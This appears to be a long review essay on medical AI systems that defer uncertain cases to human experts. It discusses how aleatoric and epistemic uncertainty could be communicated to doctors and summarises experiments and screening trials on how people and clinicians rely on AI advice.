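If Carl's doctor sees only clinical data, she avoids an unfounded recommendation but doesn't learn that his recovery rate is either 99% or 1%. That information is useless as a recommendation, but it makes her own experience much more informative. Suppose she remembers one earlier patient with the same illness, who survived. If she knows the two candidate rates, that memory raises her estimate of Carl's chance of recovery from 50% to 98%. If she doesn't, and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, it raises her estimate only to 67%.

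That benefit depends on whether the two rates are well founded, so the display should give their source. If they come from published reports on related illnesses, the doctor can judge the reports herself, but if they come from networks extrapolating far beyond their training data, the true rate may be neither of them.

When a patient has a rare illness, the system may also have plenty of data on other parts of the case. If Carl takes a blood thinner, for example, the system may have thousands of records of how it interacts with other drugs. Removing all of the system's output would remove any warning based on those records. It would be better to leave out the recommendation but keep the range of estimates, its source and any warning that rests on enough data.

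### Two sample messages

These messages are for Ruth, before the hospital adopts the blood marker, and for Carl. The system's total uncertainty is the same for both patients. The number of records in Ruth's message is invented.

Ruth's doctor would see:

> The decision on this patient is yours. The estimated chance of recovery is 50%. Of 4,000 past patients with similar measurements, 2,000 recovered. With this many records, more of the same kind would hardly change the estimate. A test that this system does not use might change it, if someone can interpret the result. The system cannot determine whether such a test exists, or which outcome this patient will have.

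Carl's doctor would see:

> The decision on this patient is yours. The system has no outcome data for patients with this illness. Some models that fit its data predict a 99% chance of recovery, and others that fit equally well predict 1%, so the 50% average is not a useful prediction. The system cannot determine which figure is right, or whether the true figure lies elsewhere. A doctor who has treated this illness, or records from another hospital, could show which is closer.

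Neither message recommends a treatment or uses the words "aleatoric" or "epistemic". A doctor doesn't need these terms to understand that similar patients had mixed outcomes, or that the system has no data on similar patients. Ruth's message also doesn't describe the uncertainty about her outcome as irreducible, because that could discourage her doctor from ordering the marker test.

Many cases will call for parts of both messages. For Grace, whose illness nobody has seen before, the system should explain that it has no data on relevant outcomes and that her outcome may remain hard to predict after doctors learn the rate. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that real cases often involve several sources of uncertainty, but argue that separating them can be useful even when it's imperfect.

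Giving the number of similar patients and their outcomes also lets the doctor compare them with the system's estimate. Omar's message would show an estimated 50% chance of recovery next to 50,000 past patients with similar hormone levels, 99% of whom recovered. His epistemic score doesn't reveal the mistake, but his doctor could spot it immediately from this comparison. The count has to come directly from the records, because a figure calculated from the straight line would repeat the error. With dozens of measurements per patient, the hospital would also have to decide which ones make two patients similar, and a poor choice could hide the mistake again.

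## Do people act differently when told which kind of uncertainty it is?

Most clinicians in LaRocco and colleagues' survey said that different causes of low confidence call for different approaches. A few experiments have tested what people actually do, but the participants were members of the public estimating house prices or insurance costs. These experiments mainly measured reliance, which is how far a person's decision follows the system's advice.

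### Does it help to show uncertainty at all?

An older pair of experiments gives a baseline, because participants saw the system's uncertainty without a split into kinds. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, asked 445 online participants to classify people from short descriptions, such as whether a student would pass or fail a class. One group worked alone, another saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Everyone judged 40 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

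Seeing the prediction greatly improved participants' accuracy. Seeing the uncertainty as well improved it slightly more, though this extra gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Participants who saw the uncertainty were also the best at knowing when they were right. In a second experiment, 600 people did equally well with a single probability or a spread of probabilities, drawn as a needle on a dial or as dots.

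Only 2 of 150 participants beat the AI when they saw its prediction alone, and 7 of 148 did when they also saw the uncertainty. Marusich and colleagues point out that people and the AI had exactly the same information, which left people little to add. The conditions were also unusually favourable, since the researchers used the true answers to check the quality of the uncertainty estimates before showing them to anyone, which a hospital can't do for a new patient.

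### Naming one kind at a time

*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on whether the kind of uncertainty makes a further difference. In each, 80 US participants recruited online estimated house prices from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the area's median household income. The most accurate tenth earned a bonus.

For each house, the participant first made an estimate alone, then saw the AI's advice and could revise the estimate. This makes it possible to calculate the weight of advice:

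weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If someone first guesses $300,000, the AI estimates $400,000 and the person then changes their guess to $350,000, the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. The AI gave a range of prices, so Holstein and colleagues used the middle of the range as its estimate. They dropped decisions with a weight below 0 or above 1.2.

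In the first experiment, 40 participants read that the AI's uncertainty was "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), and the other 40 read that it was "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). Each group took a tutorial on where its kind of uncertainty comes from, how it can be reduced and what it means for the advice. Only those who passed a test on the tutorial, with one retry allowed, went on to price 12 houses each. The stated uncertainty ranged from 3% to 90%. At 3%, an estimate of $100,000 would have a range of $97,000 to $103,000.

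The researchers fitted an equation that predicts the weight of advice from the label, the stated uncertainty and whether the participant's first guess lay inside the AI's range. The table shows the equation's predictions at three levels of uncertainty.

| Stated uncertainty | Guess outside range, aleatoric label | Guess outside range, epistemic label | Guess inside range, aleatoric label | Guess inside range, epistemic label |
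|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

When the first guess lay outside the range, people relied less on the advice as its uncertainty grew. Reliance appears to fall faster under the epistemic label, but the evidence is weak. The extra slope was −0.17, with a plausible range of about −0.36 to 0.02, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. Holstein and colleagues call this a non-significant trend in their analysis but list it as a finding in their conclusion. With 40 people per group, the experiment can't rule out either a large difference or no difference.

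Whether a participant's first guess fell inside the AI's range mattered far more than the label. Participants whose guess was inside it barely moved toward the middle, whatever the label. A wider range is more likely to contain the guess, so part of the apparent effect of uncertainty comes from where the guess falls. For example, a person under the aleatoric label guesses $300,000 when the AI's estimate is $400,000. At 10% uncertainty, the range is $360,000 to $440,000, and her predicted weight on the AI's estimate is 0.84. At 50%, the range is $200,000 to $600,000, which includes her guess, and the weight drops to 0.32. Only about a quarter of that drop comes from the added uncertainty, and the rest comes from her guess now being inside the range.

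Holstein and colleagues warn that when a very uncertain system gives a range so wide that almost any guess fits, people may take the fit as confirmation. The low weight is also hard to interpret, because a person who keeps a guess of $300,000 after seeing a range of $200,000 to $600,000 may have ignored the advice, or may have correctly concluded that it gave her no reason to change her mind.

### Showing both kinds together

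In the second experiment, all participants learned about both kinds of uncertainty and then priced 16 houses. One group saw only the AI's range. The other also saw the level of each kind of uncertainty, on a four-point scale from "very low" to "very high". Each participant's 16 houses covered every combination of levels once.

Showing people the two uncertainty levels made no significant difference to their average reliance. The mean weight of advice was 0.475 in the group that saw only the range and 0.446 in the group that also saw the levels. Within the group that saw the levels, reliance fell as either kind of uncertainty rose. The table gives the change in weight compared with "very low", for people whose first guess lay outside the range.

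| Level | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| High | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Very high | −0.27 | −0.24 |

None of the differences between the two columns was statistically significant, and directly comparing the average weights at each level also showed no reliable difference. At the "very high" level, participants relied slightly more on advice with epistemic uncertainty, by 0.05, but the plausible range runs from −0.04 to 0.14, which excludes a very large difference but not a moderate one. If anything, this difference is in the opposite direction to the trend in the first experiment.

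When both kinds of uncertainty were very high, participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.18 and a median weight of 0, so they ignored it entirely in at least half of those decisions. A first guess inside the range again lowered reliance, by 0.38 when both kinds were very low.

Holstein and colleagues suggest that people treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently when they see only one, but alike when they see both. The design of the advice allows a simpler explanation. The width of the range depended on the total uncertainty, and each kind supplied half of the total on average, so more of either kind widened the range by about the same amount. A participant who ignored the two uncertainty levels and looked only at the width would have produced much the same pattern.

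One result suggests that the levels had some effect. When uncertainty of either kind was high or very high, participants who saw the split rejected the advice outright more often than those who saw only the range. After correction for multiple comparisons, this difference was significant for aleatoric uncertainty (p = 0.026) and narrowly missed significance for epistemic uncertainty (p = 0.053). The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated before designers rely on it. Even if it holds up, it means that the words "very high" put people off, not that people distinguished between the two kinds of uncertainty.

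### A larger experiment finds a difference

In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) found that the kind of uncertainty matters. They asked 240 participants to predict health insurance costs with an AI's help, and compared each kind of uncertainty with a baseline in which the AI communicated none. Both kinds significantly reduced reliance on the AI, and aleatoric uncertainty reduced it more. Participants were also modestly more satisfied with the system, and rated it as more useful, when it communicated its uncertainty.

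An earlier conference version, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2025), in *Layers of Uncertainty*, also describes 240 participants and an insurance task, but the account differs in one important way. There, higher uncertainty of either kind lowered trust, while lower uncertainty raised it above the level for predictions shown without uncertainty. The 2026 version reports only that both kinds reduced reliance. The two accounts may be compatible. Suppose the weight of advice is 0.50 without any uncertainty, 0.55 when the system reports low uncertainty and 0.35 when it reports high uncertainty. The average with uncertainty is then 0.45, which is a reduction overall, even though the low-uncertainty messages increased reliance. (These numbers are invented.)

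The difference matters for a deferral system. If reports of low uncertainty raise reliance, then displaying uncertainty can both raise and lower reliance, as it should. If every report lowers reliance, people are treating any mention of uncertainty as a warning. The 2025 version also lists a modest gain in perceived trust, which the 2026 version leaves out. In both versions, aleatoric uncertainty had the stronger effect.

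One line of psychological theory predicts the opposite order. Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, a tendency called ambiguity aversion, and Holstein and colleagues used it to predict that uncertainty would lower reliance. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum link this aversion to epistemic uncertainty in particular. On their account, people avoid betting on their own ignorance when the answer seems knowable, but mind much less when the outcome seems random. Epistemic uncertainty should therefore put people off more than aleatoric uncertainty.

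The wording may explain part of the conflict. "Randomness in the data" or "data uncertainty" could easily sound like a fault in the data, and advice built on faulty data deserves less trust. "We have seen few cases like this" may sound more modest and honest. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it is another reason to describe the records themselves, as the sample messages for Ruth and Carl do, and to avoid naming the kind of uncertainty.

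### How much reliance was warranted?

To judge whether any of these reactions was sensible, one needs to know how much weight the advice deserved. A simple model gives an answer. A house has an expected price, given the facts everyone can see, and its actual price varies around that by chance with variance v. The AI's estimate of the expected price has an error with variance a², and the person's own estimate has an error with variance h². If the errors are independent and neither estimate is systematically too high or too low, a final estimate that puts weight w on the advice has an expected squared error of

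w²a² + (1 − w)²h² + v.

The chance variation v adds the same amount whatever w is, so it has no influence on the best choice of w, which is

w = h² / (h² + a²).

If the person's typical error is $100,000 and the AI's is $50,000, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 0.8. If the AI's error grows to $200,000 because it has seen few such houses, the best weight falls to 0.2. If instead the housing market becomes twice as erratic, the best weight stays at 0.8. The person therefore has reason to turn to someone who knows more when the AI lacks knowledge, but not when the only problem is noise that nobody can predict.

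The person using the AI may not have the knowledge it lacks. An unusual house is probably unfamiliar to her too. If her error doubles to $200,000 while the AI's doubles to $100,000, the best weight on the AI's estimate is still 0.8. Epistemic uncertainty is a reason to rely less on the AI only if the case is more familiar to the person than to the AI, as it is for a doctor who has treated Carl's illness.

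Private knowledge can also make aleatoric uncertainty matter. Suppose the person knows things about the house that the AI doesn't measure, such as damp in the cellar, and these account for a part k of the variance v. The best weight becomes

w = h² / (h² + a² + k).

If the errors are still $100,000 and $50,000, and the known part has a standard deviation of $150,000, the best weight on the system's estimate drops from 0.8 to 0.29. Ruth's doctor is in this position if she has the marker result, so a large aleatoric figure is a good reason for her to rely less on the system.

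The participants in these experiments had little such knowledge. Those who priced houses saw four facts and could add only what they already knew about US house prices, and Holstein and colleagues did not measure or control for their expertise. Under the simple model, they should have kept their reliance steady as aleatoric uncertainty rose, but they reduced it about as much as they did for epistemic uncertainty. In the insurance experiment, the larger reduction for aleatoric uncertainty would be warranted only if participants knew something about the insured people that the system did not.

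Holstein and colleagues studied how much people relied on the advice but did not assess whether they relied on it appropriately. Their description of how they generated the advice makes it possible to partly check this, and the results differ between the two experiments.

In the first experiment, the researchers shifted the middle of the AI's range away from each house's real price by three quarters of the stated uncertainty. The AI was off by 15% at 20% uncertainty and by 60% at 80%, under either label. Real market noise would have thrown off participants' guesses too, but these errors affected only the AI, so a participant's guess, based on the true facts about the house, could correct a badly shifted estimate. Relying less on the AI as the range widened was therefore the right response under both labels, even though the tutorial's account of data uncertainty might suggest otherwise. The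 experiment shows how people react to the labels, but it can't show that they were wrong to treat noise and ignorance alike.

In the second experiment, the AI's error had a random part and a part that grew with its epistemic uncertainty, but no part that grew with aleatoric uncertainty. A wider range therefore meant worse advice only if the extra width was epistemic. Participants who saw the levels of both kinds of uncertainty had the information they needed to respond to them differently, but on average they did not. Moving from very low to very high aleatoric uncertainty cut their reliance by 0.27, even though the experiment was designed so that this change did not make the advice less accurate.

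This is the clearest evidence in these studies that people fail to use the distinction. The participants had passed several comprehension tests just beforehand, which suggests that understanding the definitions is not enough to make people act on them. The evidence is limited, though, because the participants didn't know how the researchers had generated the errors. They also received guidance on using uncertainty in their decisions, so they may partly have been doing what they thought the guidance recommended.

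### Do people choose different actions?

In the price experiments, people could only move their estimate nearer to the advice or leave it alone. They could not order a survey of the house or phone an estate agent. Investors can respond to uncertainty in several ways, so research on them comes closer to the choice a doctor faces.

The psychological distinction is close to the one in machine learning. Fox and Ülkümen (2011) trace the aleatory conception to the mathematics of games of chance and the epistemic conception to Pascal's wager about whether God exists. People can disagree about which description fits the stock market. In *Investor Behavior Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Walters, Ülkümen and colleagues (2023) measured how knowable (epistemic) and how random (aleatoric) investors considered the market's uncertainty to be.

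Walters and colleagues report that investors who saw the market as more knowable were more likely to seek guidance from experts and responded more to the available information when deciding whether to invest. Those who saw it as more random tended to diversify their investments. Similarly, a doctor can consult a colleague or prepare for a treatment to fail.

In a survey of 354 investors, about half had a financial adviser. Of the investors with advisers, those who rated the market as more knowable paid higher fees relative to their assets, while ratings of randomness were not reliably related to fees. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of knowability went with about 0.29 more changes to the investor's portfolio, and each extra point of randomness went with about 0.22 more. Walters and colleagues had not expected the second result. They suggest that an investor who sees a fall in price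 as random may expect the price to bounce back, and buy. If so, some people trade more when they see price changes as random, though an adviser might hope they would leave their portfolios alone.

A survey can't show that the belief causes the behaviour, because confidence might lead investors both to think the market is knowable and to pay for advice. Walters and colleagues therefore tried to change the belief. They showed people the same stock movements either as prices, to make the future seem knowable, or as percentage changes from one period to the next, to make it seem random.

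A check with 406 people suggests that the format changed only the kind of uncertainty, not the amount. Participants gave a range that would probably contain the value of $1,000 invested in Facebook for a month. The ranges were about $229 wide when the charts showed the ordinary movements and $316 wide when the researchers had doubled them, but the format of the chart made no reliable difference to the width. Holstein and colleagues' second experiment did not separate kind from amount, because more uncertainty of either kind also meant a wider range.

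The format affected people's choices. Perceived knowability accounted for about 36% of its effect on how much they would pay for financial advice, while perceived randomness made no reliable contribution. Perceived randomness accounted for about 72% of the effect on diversification, and perceived knowability for 18%. These percentages are rough because they depend on statistical assumptions about what causes what. In three further studies, the more random people thought an outcome was, the more their appetite for risk influenced whether they accepted an uncertain investment.

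The chart result suggests that people can match their actions to the kind of uncertainty without learning technical terms. It also suggests that a designer who chooses a graph for layout reasons might push a doctor toward calling a colleague or toward accepting the odds. But the investors formed their own view of the market. No system told them which kind of uncertainty they faced or deferred a decision to them.

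### What reliance leaves out

The experiments on AI advice also have a gap that even much larger samples would not fix. None of their participants was an expert who received a deferred case. Participants always saw the AI's estimate, while a doctor who takes over a case may have no recommendation to rely on. She may also have private knowledge, which the house-price participants mostly lacked.

Measuring only reliance can also miss the benefit of knowing the kind of uncertainty. Suppose two doctors equally distrust the system's 50% estimates for Ruth and Carl. One orders the marker test for Ruth and calls a specialist for Carl, which on the earlier figures gives an expected penalty of 0.11 per patient. The other calls the specialist for Ruth and orders tests for Carl, which helps neither patient and gives an expected penalty of 0.60. An experiment that recorded only reliance would score the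 two doctors the same.

A message about the kind of uncertainty might also change how much people rely on the system without improving what they do next. In the insurance experiment, people relied less on the AI when its uncertainty was aleatoric, but their predictions could have become better or worse as a result. To find out whether the distinction helps with deferral, researchers would have to give professionals cases that a system has handed over and tell only some of them which kind of uncertainty was the reason. The professionals would then choose whether to order a test, consult a colleague or decide immediately, and the researchers would compare patient outcomes.

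## How do practising experts respond to uncertain or deferring systems?

Researchers have also studied pharmacists, doctors and radiologists working on tasks from their own fields. In some studies the system showed its uncertainty, and in others it deferred. In a few it did neither, but those studies show how experts handle wrong advice.

### Pharmacists who saw the system's uncertainty

Pharmacists check that each bottle contains the right pills before it leaves the pharmacy. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 US pharmacists on a mock version of this task. Each pharmacist compared photographs of filled bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected the bottles, 100 times with AI help and 100 without. The system showed its uncertainty to half of the pharmacists and never deferred.

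Lester and colleagues gave 15 of 30 pharmacists "black-box" advice, a set of checkboxes showing whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other 15 also saw a histogram of 50 probabilities from Monte Carlo dropout, with no label for the kind of uncertainty. The system is normally right about 98% of the time, but the researchers lowered its accuracy to 79% so that the pharmacists would encounter enough errors.

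The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The figures without AI repeat because there was no advice to divide them by.

| Situation | Images | No AI | Black-box advice | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rightly accepts a correct fill | 60 | 94.6 | 99.2 | 94.1 |
| AI rightly rejects a wrong fill | 22 | 81.2 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| AI wrongly rejects a correct fill | 16 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 86.2 |
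| AI wrongly accepts a wrong fill | 2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| All | 100 | 91.3 | 94.2 | 93.1 |

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protects against bad advice to accept a wrong fill, but that result comes from only two images. With fifteen pharmacists per group, 83.3% is 25 correct decisions out of 30 and 76.7% is 23. There is stronger evidence, from 22 images, that the histogram helped pharmacists catch wrong fills when the AI also rejected them.

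They also suggest that the histogram made pharmacists more cautious, so that they rejected more bottles regardless of the advice. In the third row, however, the histogram group rejected fewer bottles than the black-box group. It is more accurate to say that the histogram group followed the advice less closely, which was true in three of the four situations. This helps when the advice is wrong but hurts when it is right, as it nearly always is with a good system.

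Suppose a pharmacy fills 1,200 bottles a week, 18 of them wrongly, and the AI's advice is always correct. If the rates in the table carried over, pharmacists with the histogram would needlessly reject about 70 correct bottles a week, compared with 9 for the black-box group. They would miss about 0.7 wrong fills a week, compared with 1.5. Many pharmacists would accept about 60 extra rechecks a week to stop roughly three more wrong prescriptions a month, but overall accuracy doesn't show this trade-off.

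The histogram group was faster in all four situations, by between 0.3 and 1.9 seconds. When the AI rightly rejected a wrong fill, they took 5.4 seconds and the other group took 6.3. When it wrongly rejected a correct fill, they took 7.6 seconds and the other group took 9.3, and both groups were slower than pharmacists without help. The extra information evidently didn't slow people down, but it may not have made them faster, because the histogram group was about seven years younger on average, and such differences matter with only fifteen people in each group. The comparison with pharmacists working without AI is weaker still, because the block without AI used different images.

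### Can doctors learn that the advice is wrong?

A doctor who isn't shown a histogram might still learn from her patients' outcomes that a system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with physicians they recruited online, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. The system neither showed uncertainty nor deferred.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to recovery. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. In Experiment 1, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. In Experiment 2, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness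 for each labelled group from 0 to 100.

| | Correct rating | Treated, "high" label | Treated, "low" label | Rating, "high" label | Rating, "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 50 | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2 | 0 | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In Experiment 1, acting on the label could partly make it appear correct. Physicians treated more of the patients labelled "high", so more of those patients recovered, about 65% compared with 48% at these treatment rates. The average physician also left only three of them untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug. This explanation doesn't apply to Experiment 2, where both groups recovered equally often whatever the physician did. The ratings still differed by 20 points, and the physicians credited a useless drug with a moderate effect.

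Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the label may have been reasonable for doctors who knew nothing about the disease and had no other information about the patients. They suspect that physicians would have given more weight to the outcomes if the instructions had called the AI experimental, but no group in the study saw such a warning, so this is a guess. The results are still worrying for Omar, whose doctor would have to spot the system's mistake from patients' outcomes, because the physicians in the study had simpler evidence and mostly failed to use it.

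Expertise doesn't fully protect people from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong advice, because the higher figures include any help from correct advice.

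### When the system defers part of a diagnosis

Hiding a prediction that is probably wrong should prevent this harm. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which found that clinicians missed more treatments after a deferral, also shows how well this works. Its AI gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 for pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease, and each condition had its own treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see "the model defers to you" in place of the misleading ones. The second group therefore saw both scores and deferrals, but never for the same condition.

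The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or the system withheld it.

| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Replacing a misleading score with a deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Clinicians who read "defers to you" beside pneumonia failed to give needed antibiotics about as often as those who saw a misleading score. They may have misread the deferral as a negative result, but Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the scores still on the screen drew attention to the other conditions. If those scores were the reason, deferring the whole case would do less harm than deferring part of it.

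The figures without AI come from each clinician's first three cases, so fatigue or practice could account for some of the difference. The randomised comparison is between the last two columns, but the paper reports significance tests only against the first column. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A hospital can't do that, so a real system would show clinicians some wrong predictions.

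Among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher after a deferral than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among those who hadn't. This suggests training could help, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and more older clinicians, and the study was too small to test differences between subgroups.

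Clinicians rated cases with deferrals as slightly harder, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) describes how clinicians "perk up" and monitor a case more closely when something makes them uneasy. Bondi and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why a deferral notice improved people's judgements of wildlife photographs. If the clinicians in the hospital study did become more alert, it wasn't enough to restore their original accuracy.

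### Deferral in breast screening

The largest clinical tests of deferral have been in breast screening, where most mammograms are normal and European programmes usually have two radiologists read each one. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated a system that decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest. Alone, the AI found fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than a radiologist. With referral, it decided 63% of cases, while sensitivity (the share of cancers found) rose by 2.6 percentage points and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) by 1.0.

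Such gains are possible because different cases are hard for people and for machines. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared physicians with an AI on chest X-rays that might show acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure. On the 21% of images where the AI was uncertain, physicians were right 70% of the time and the AI 60%. On the images where physicians were uncertain, about 6% on average, the AI was right 79% of the time and the physicians 63%. Both were uncertain about fewer than 2% of the images. Both studies' comparisons are retrospective, and no radiologist or physician received a deferral, so neither study can show the change in behaviour that Jabbour and colleagues found.

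*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 119 German radiologists who used a related design with real patients. The system tagged mammograms "normal" when it was confident that they were. If a radiologist judged a case unsuspicious but the system rated it highly suspicious, the system showed an alert and marked the area. The radiologists still read every mammogram, so the system sorted cases but did not fully decide any.

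Among 461,818 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.7 without it. With the system, they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. Radiologists chose whether to use the system for each mammogram, and they used it more for cases it would tag as normal. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this, but a randomised trial would be more convincing.

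The alerts provide rare evidence of how experts respond to contrary advice in daily work. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and accepted 1,077 (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They did not agree blindly, likely in part because they had already committed to their own judgement, unlike Dratsch and colleagues' readers, who saw the suggestion while rating.

Other programmes have reduced human reading further. France's Institut national du cancer summarises a trial with 31,301 women in which the AI cleared low-risk mammograms with no human reader, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The researchers also had every mammogram read in the standard way to compare the two strategies on the same women. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI strategy found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women.

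The Swedish MASAI trial kept a human reader for every case. It randomly assigned over 100,000 women to standard double reading or to a system that sent low-risk cases to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two, according to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the trial's workload and detection figures.

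| Programme | What happened to low-risk cases | Workload | Cancers found | False alarms or recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German study | Radiologists read them with a "normal" tag | No measured comparison | Up 18% | Recalls roughly unchanged |
| Trial with automatic clearing | No human read them | Down 63.6% | Up 15% | Recalls up nearly 15% |
| Swedish trial | One radiologist read them instead of two | Down 44.3% | 6.1 per 1,000 instead of 5.1 | False alarms unchanged |

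Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if it prevents harm later. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports that the Swedish trial found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Interval cancers appear between screening rounds, often because a reader missed them or they grow fast.

The main worry with automatic clearing is that some of the cleared cases will be cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied an AI to past examinations from Norway. If the AI had cleared the 70% of mammograms with the lowest scores, it would have cleared 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found and 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers. The radiologists hadn't caught the interval cancers either, but automatic clearing would remove any chance of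 a better reader catching them.

Radiologists in the German study knew little about why a case reached them untagged. The system might have been uncertain, or it might have rated the case highly suspicious and withheld its alert until they had made their own judgement. If it was uncertain, they couldn't tell whether the cause was an ambiguous shadow or a type of image the system had rarely seen. Hekler and Buettner describe a similar lack of explanation in autonomous systems that screen for diabetic eye disease, one of which operates at more than 1,000 US sites.

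### What changes when experts see only the deferred cases?

An expert's work changes when a system decides the clear cases, even if she reads the remaining cases exactly as before. Researchers can measure some of these changes from existing data.

Deferral leaves experts with harder cases. In Bondi and colleagues' data, individual volunteers had labelled about 96% of the Serengeti wildlife photographs correctly, but participants who saw only deferred photographs were right about 60% of the time. The two groups were different people, and the deferred photographs were specially chosen, so the size of the drop is specific to that experiment. The result still shows that an expert's overall record can be a poor guide to her accuracy on deferred cases. A hospital that used that record to estimate the benefit of deferral would overestimate the benefit.

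The base rate, or how common the disease is among the cases a radiologist sees, also changes. In the German study's AI group, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. It found 15.7 per 1,000 among mammograms without a "normal" tag and 0.13 per 1,000 among those with one. These counts leave out any cancers that radiologists missed, perhaps because the tag reassured them. A radiologist who saw only untagged mammograms should therefore take the same sign more seriously. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. By Bayes' rule, a woman with that shadow would have a 6% chance of cancer in the whole group and a 14% chance in the untagged group. This assumes that the shadow is equally informative in both groups, which may not hold if the AI already used it to sort the mammograms.

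The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial instead shifted towards treating less. Nobody had told them how common each condition was among the deferred cases, a figure that a deferral message could easily include.

Deferred cases take longer to read. German radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged mammograms and 67 seconds on the others. About 59% of the AI group's mammograms had the tag, but removing those would cut reading time by only about 46%. A manager who set staffing by the number of remaining cases would leave radiologists too little time for each. That might cause more errors, but this is conjecture because the German radiologists were still reading both tagged and untagged mammograms. Hunton and colleagues list lack of time and high workload among the conditions that may stop clinicians from recognising a wrong AI answer, but don't measure the effect.

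Loss of practice is also conjecture. Hunton and colleagues warn that clinicians who hand clinical reasoning to AI could lose skills in the long term. They are writing about chatbots that doctors consult, and deferral might have different effects. An expert who sees only hard cases gets more practice at those and less at recognising the normal range, which she may need to judge the hard ones. The screening studies can't settle this because they measured cancers, recalls and workload, not changes in radiologists' unaided skill over the years.

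### Did anyone tell the experts which kind of uncertainty it was?

None of these studies recorded what practising experts did when they received a deferred case and were told which kind of uncertainty had caused the deferral. The pharmacists saw a spread of probabilities but no deferrals. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians saw deferrals without reasons, and the German radiologists had to interpret the absence of a tag. Clinicians' stated preferences and lay participants' responses to labels don't show what a doctor does with a patient.

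The experts also had few ways to respond. Pharmacists could accept or reject a bottle, and clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial could choose treatments. Neither group could order another test, call a colleague or look up similar cases, which are the actions that the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to guide.
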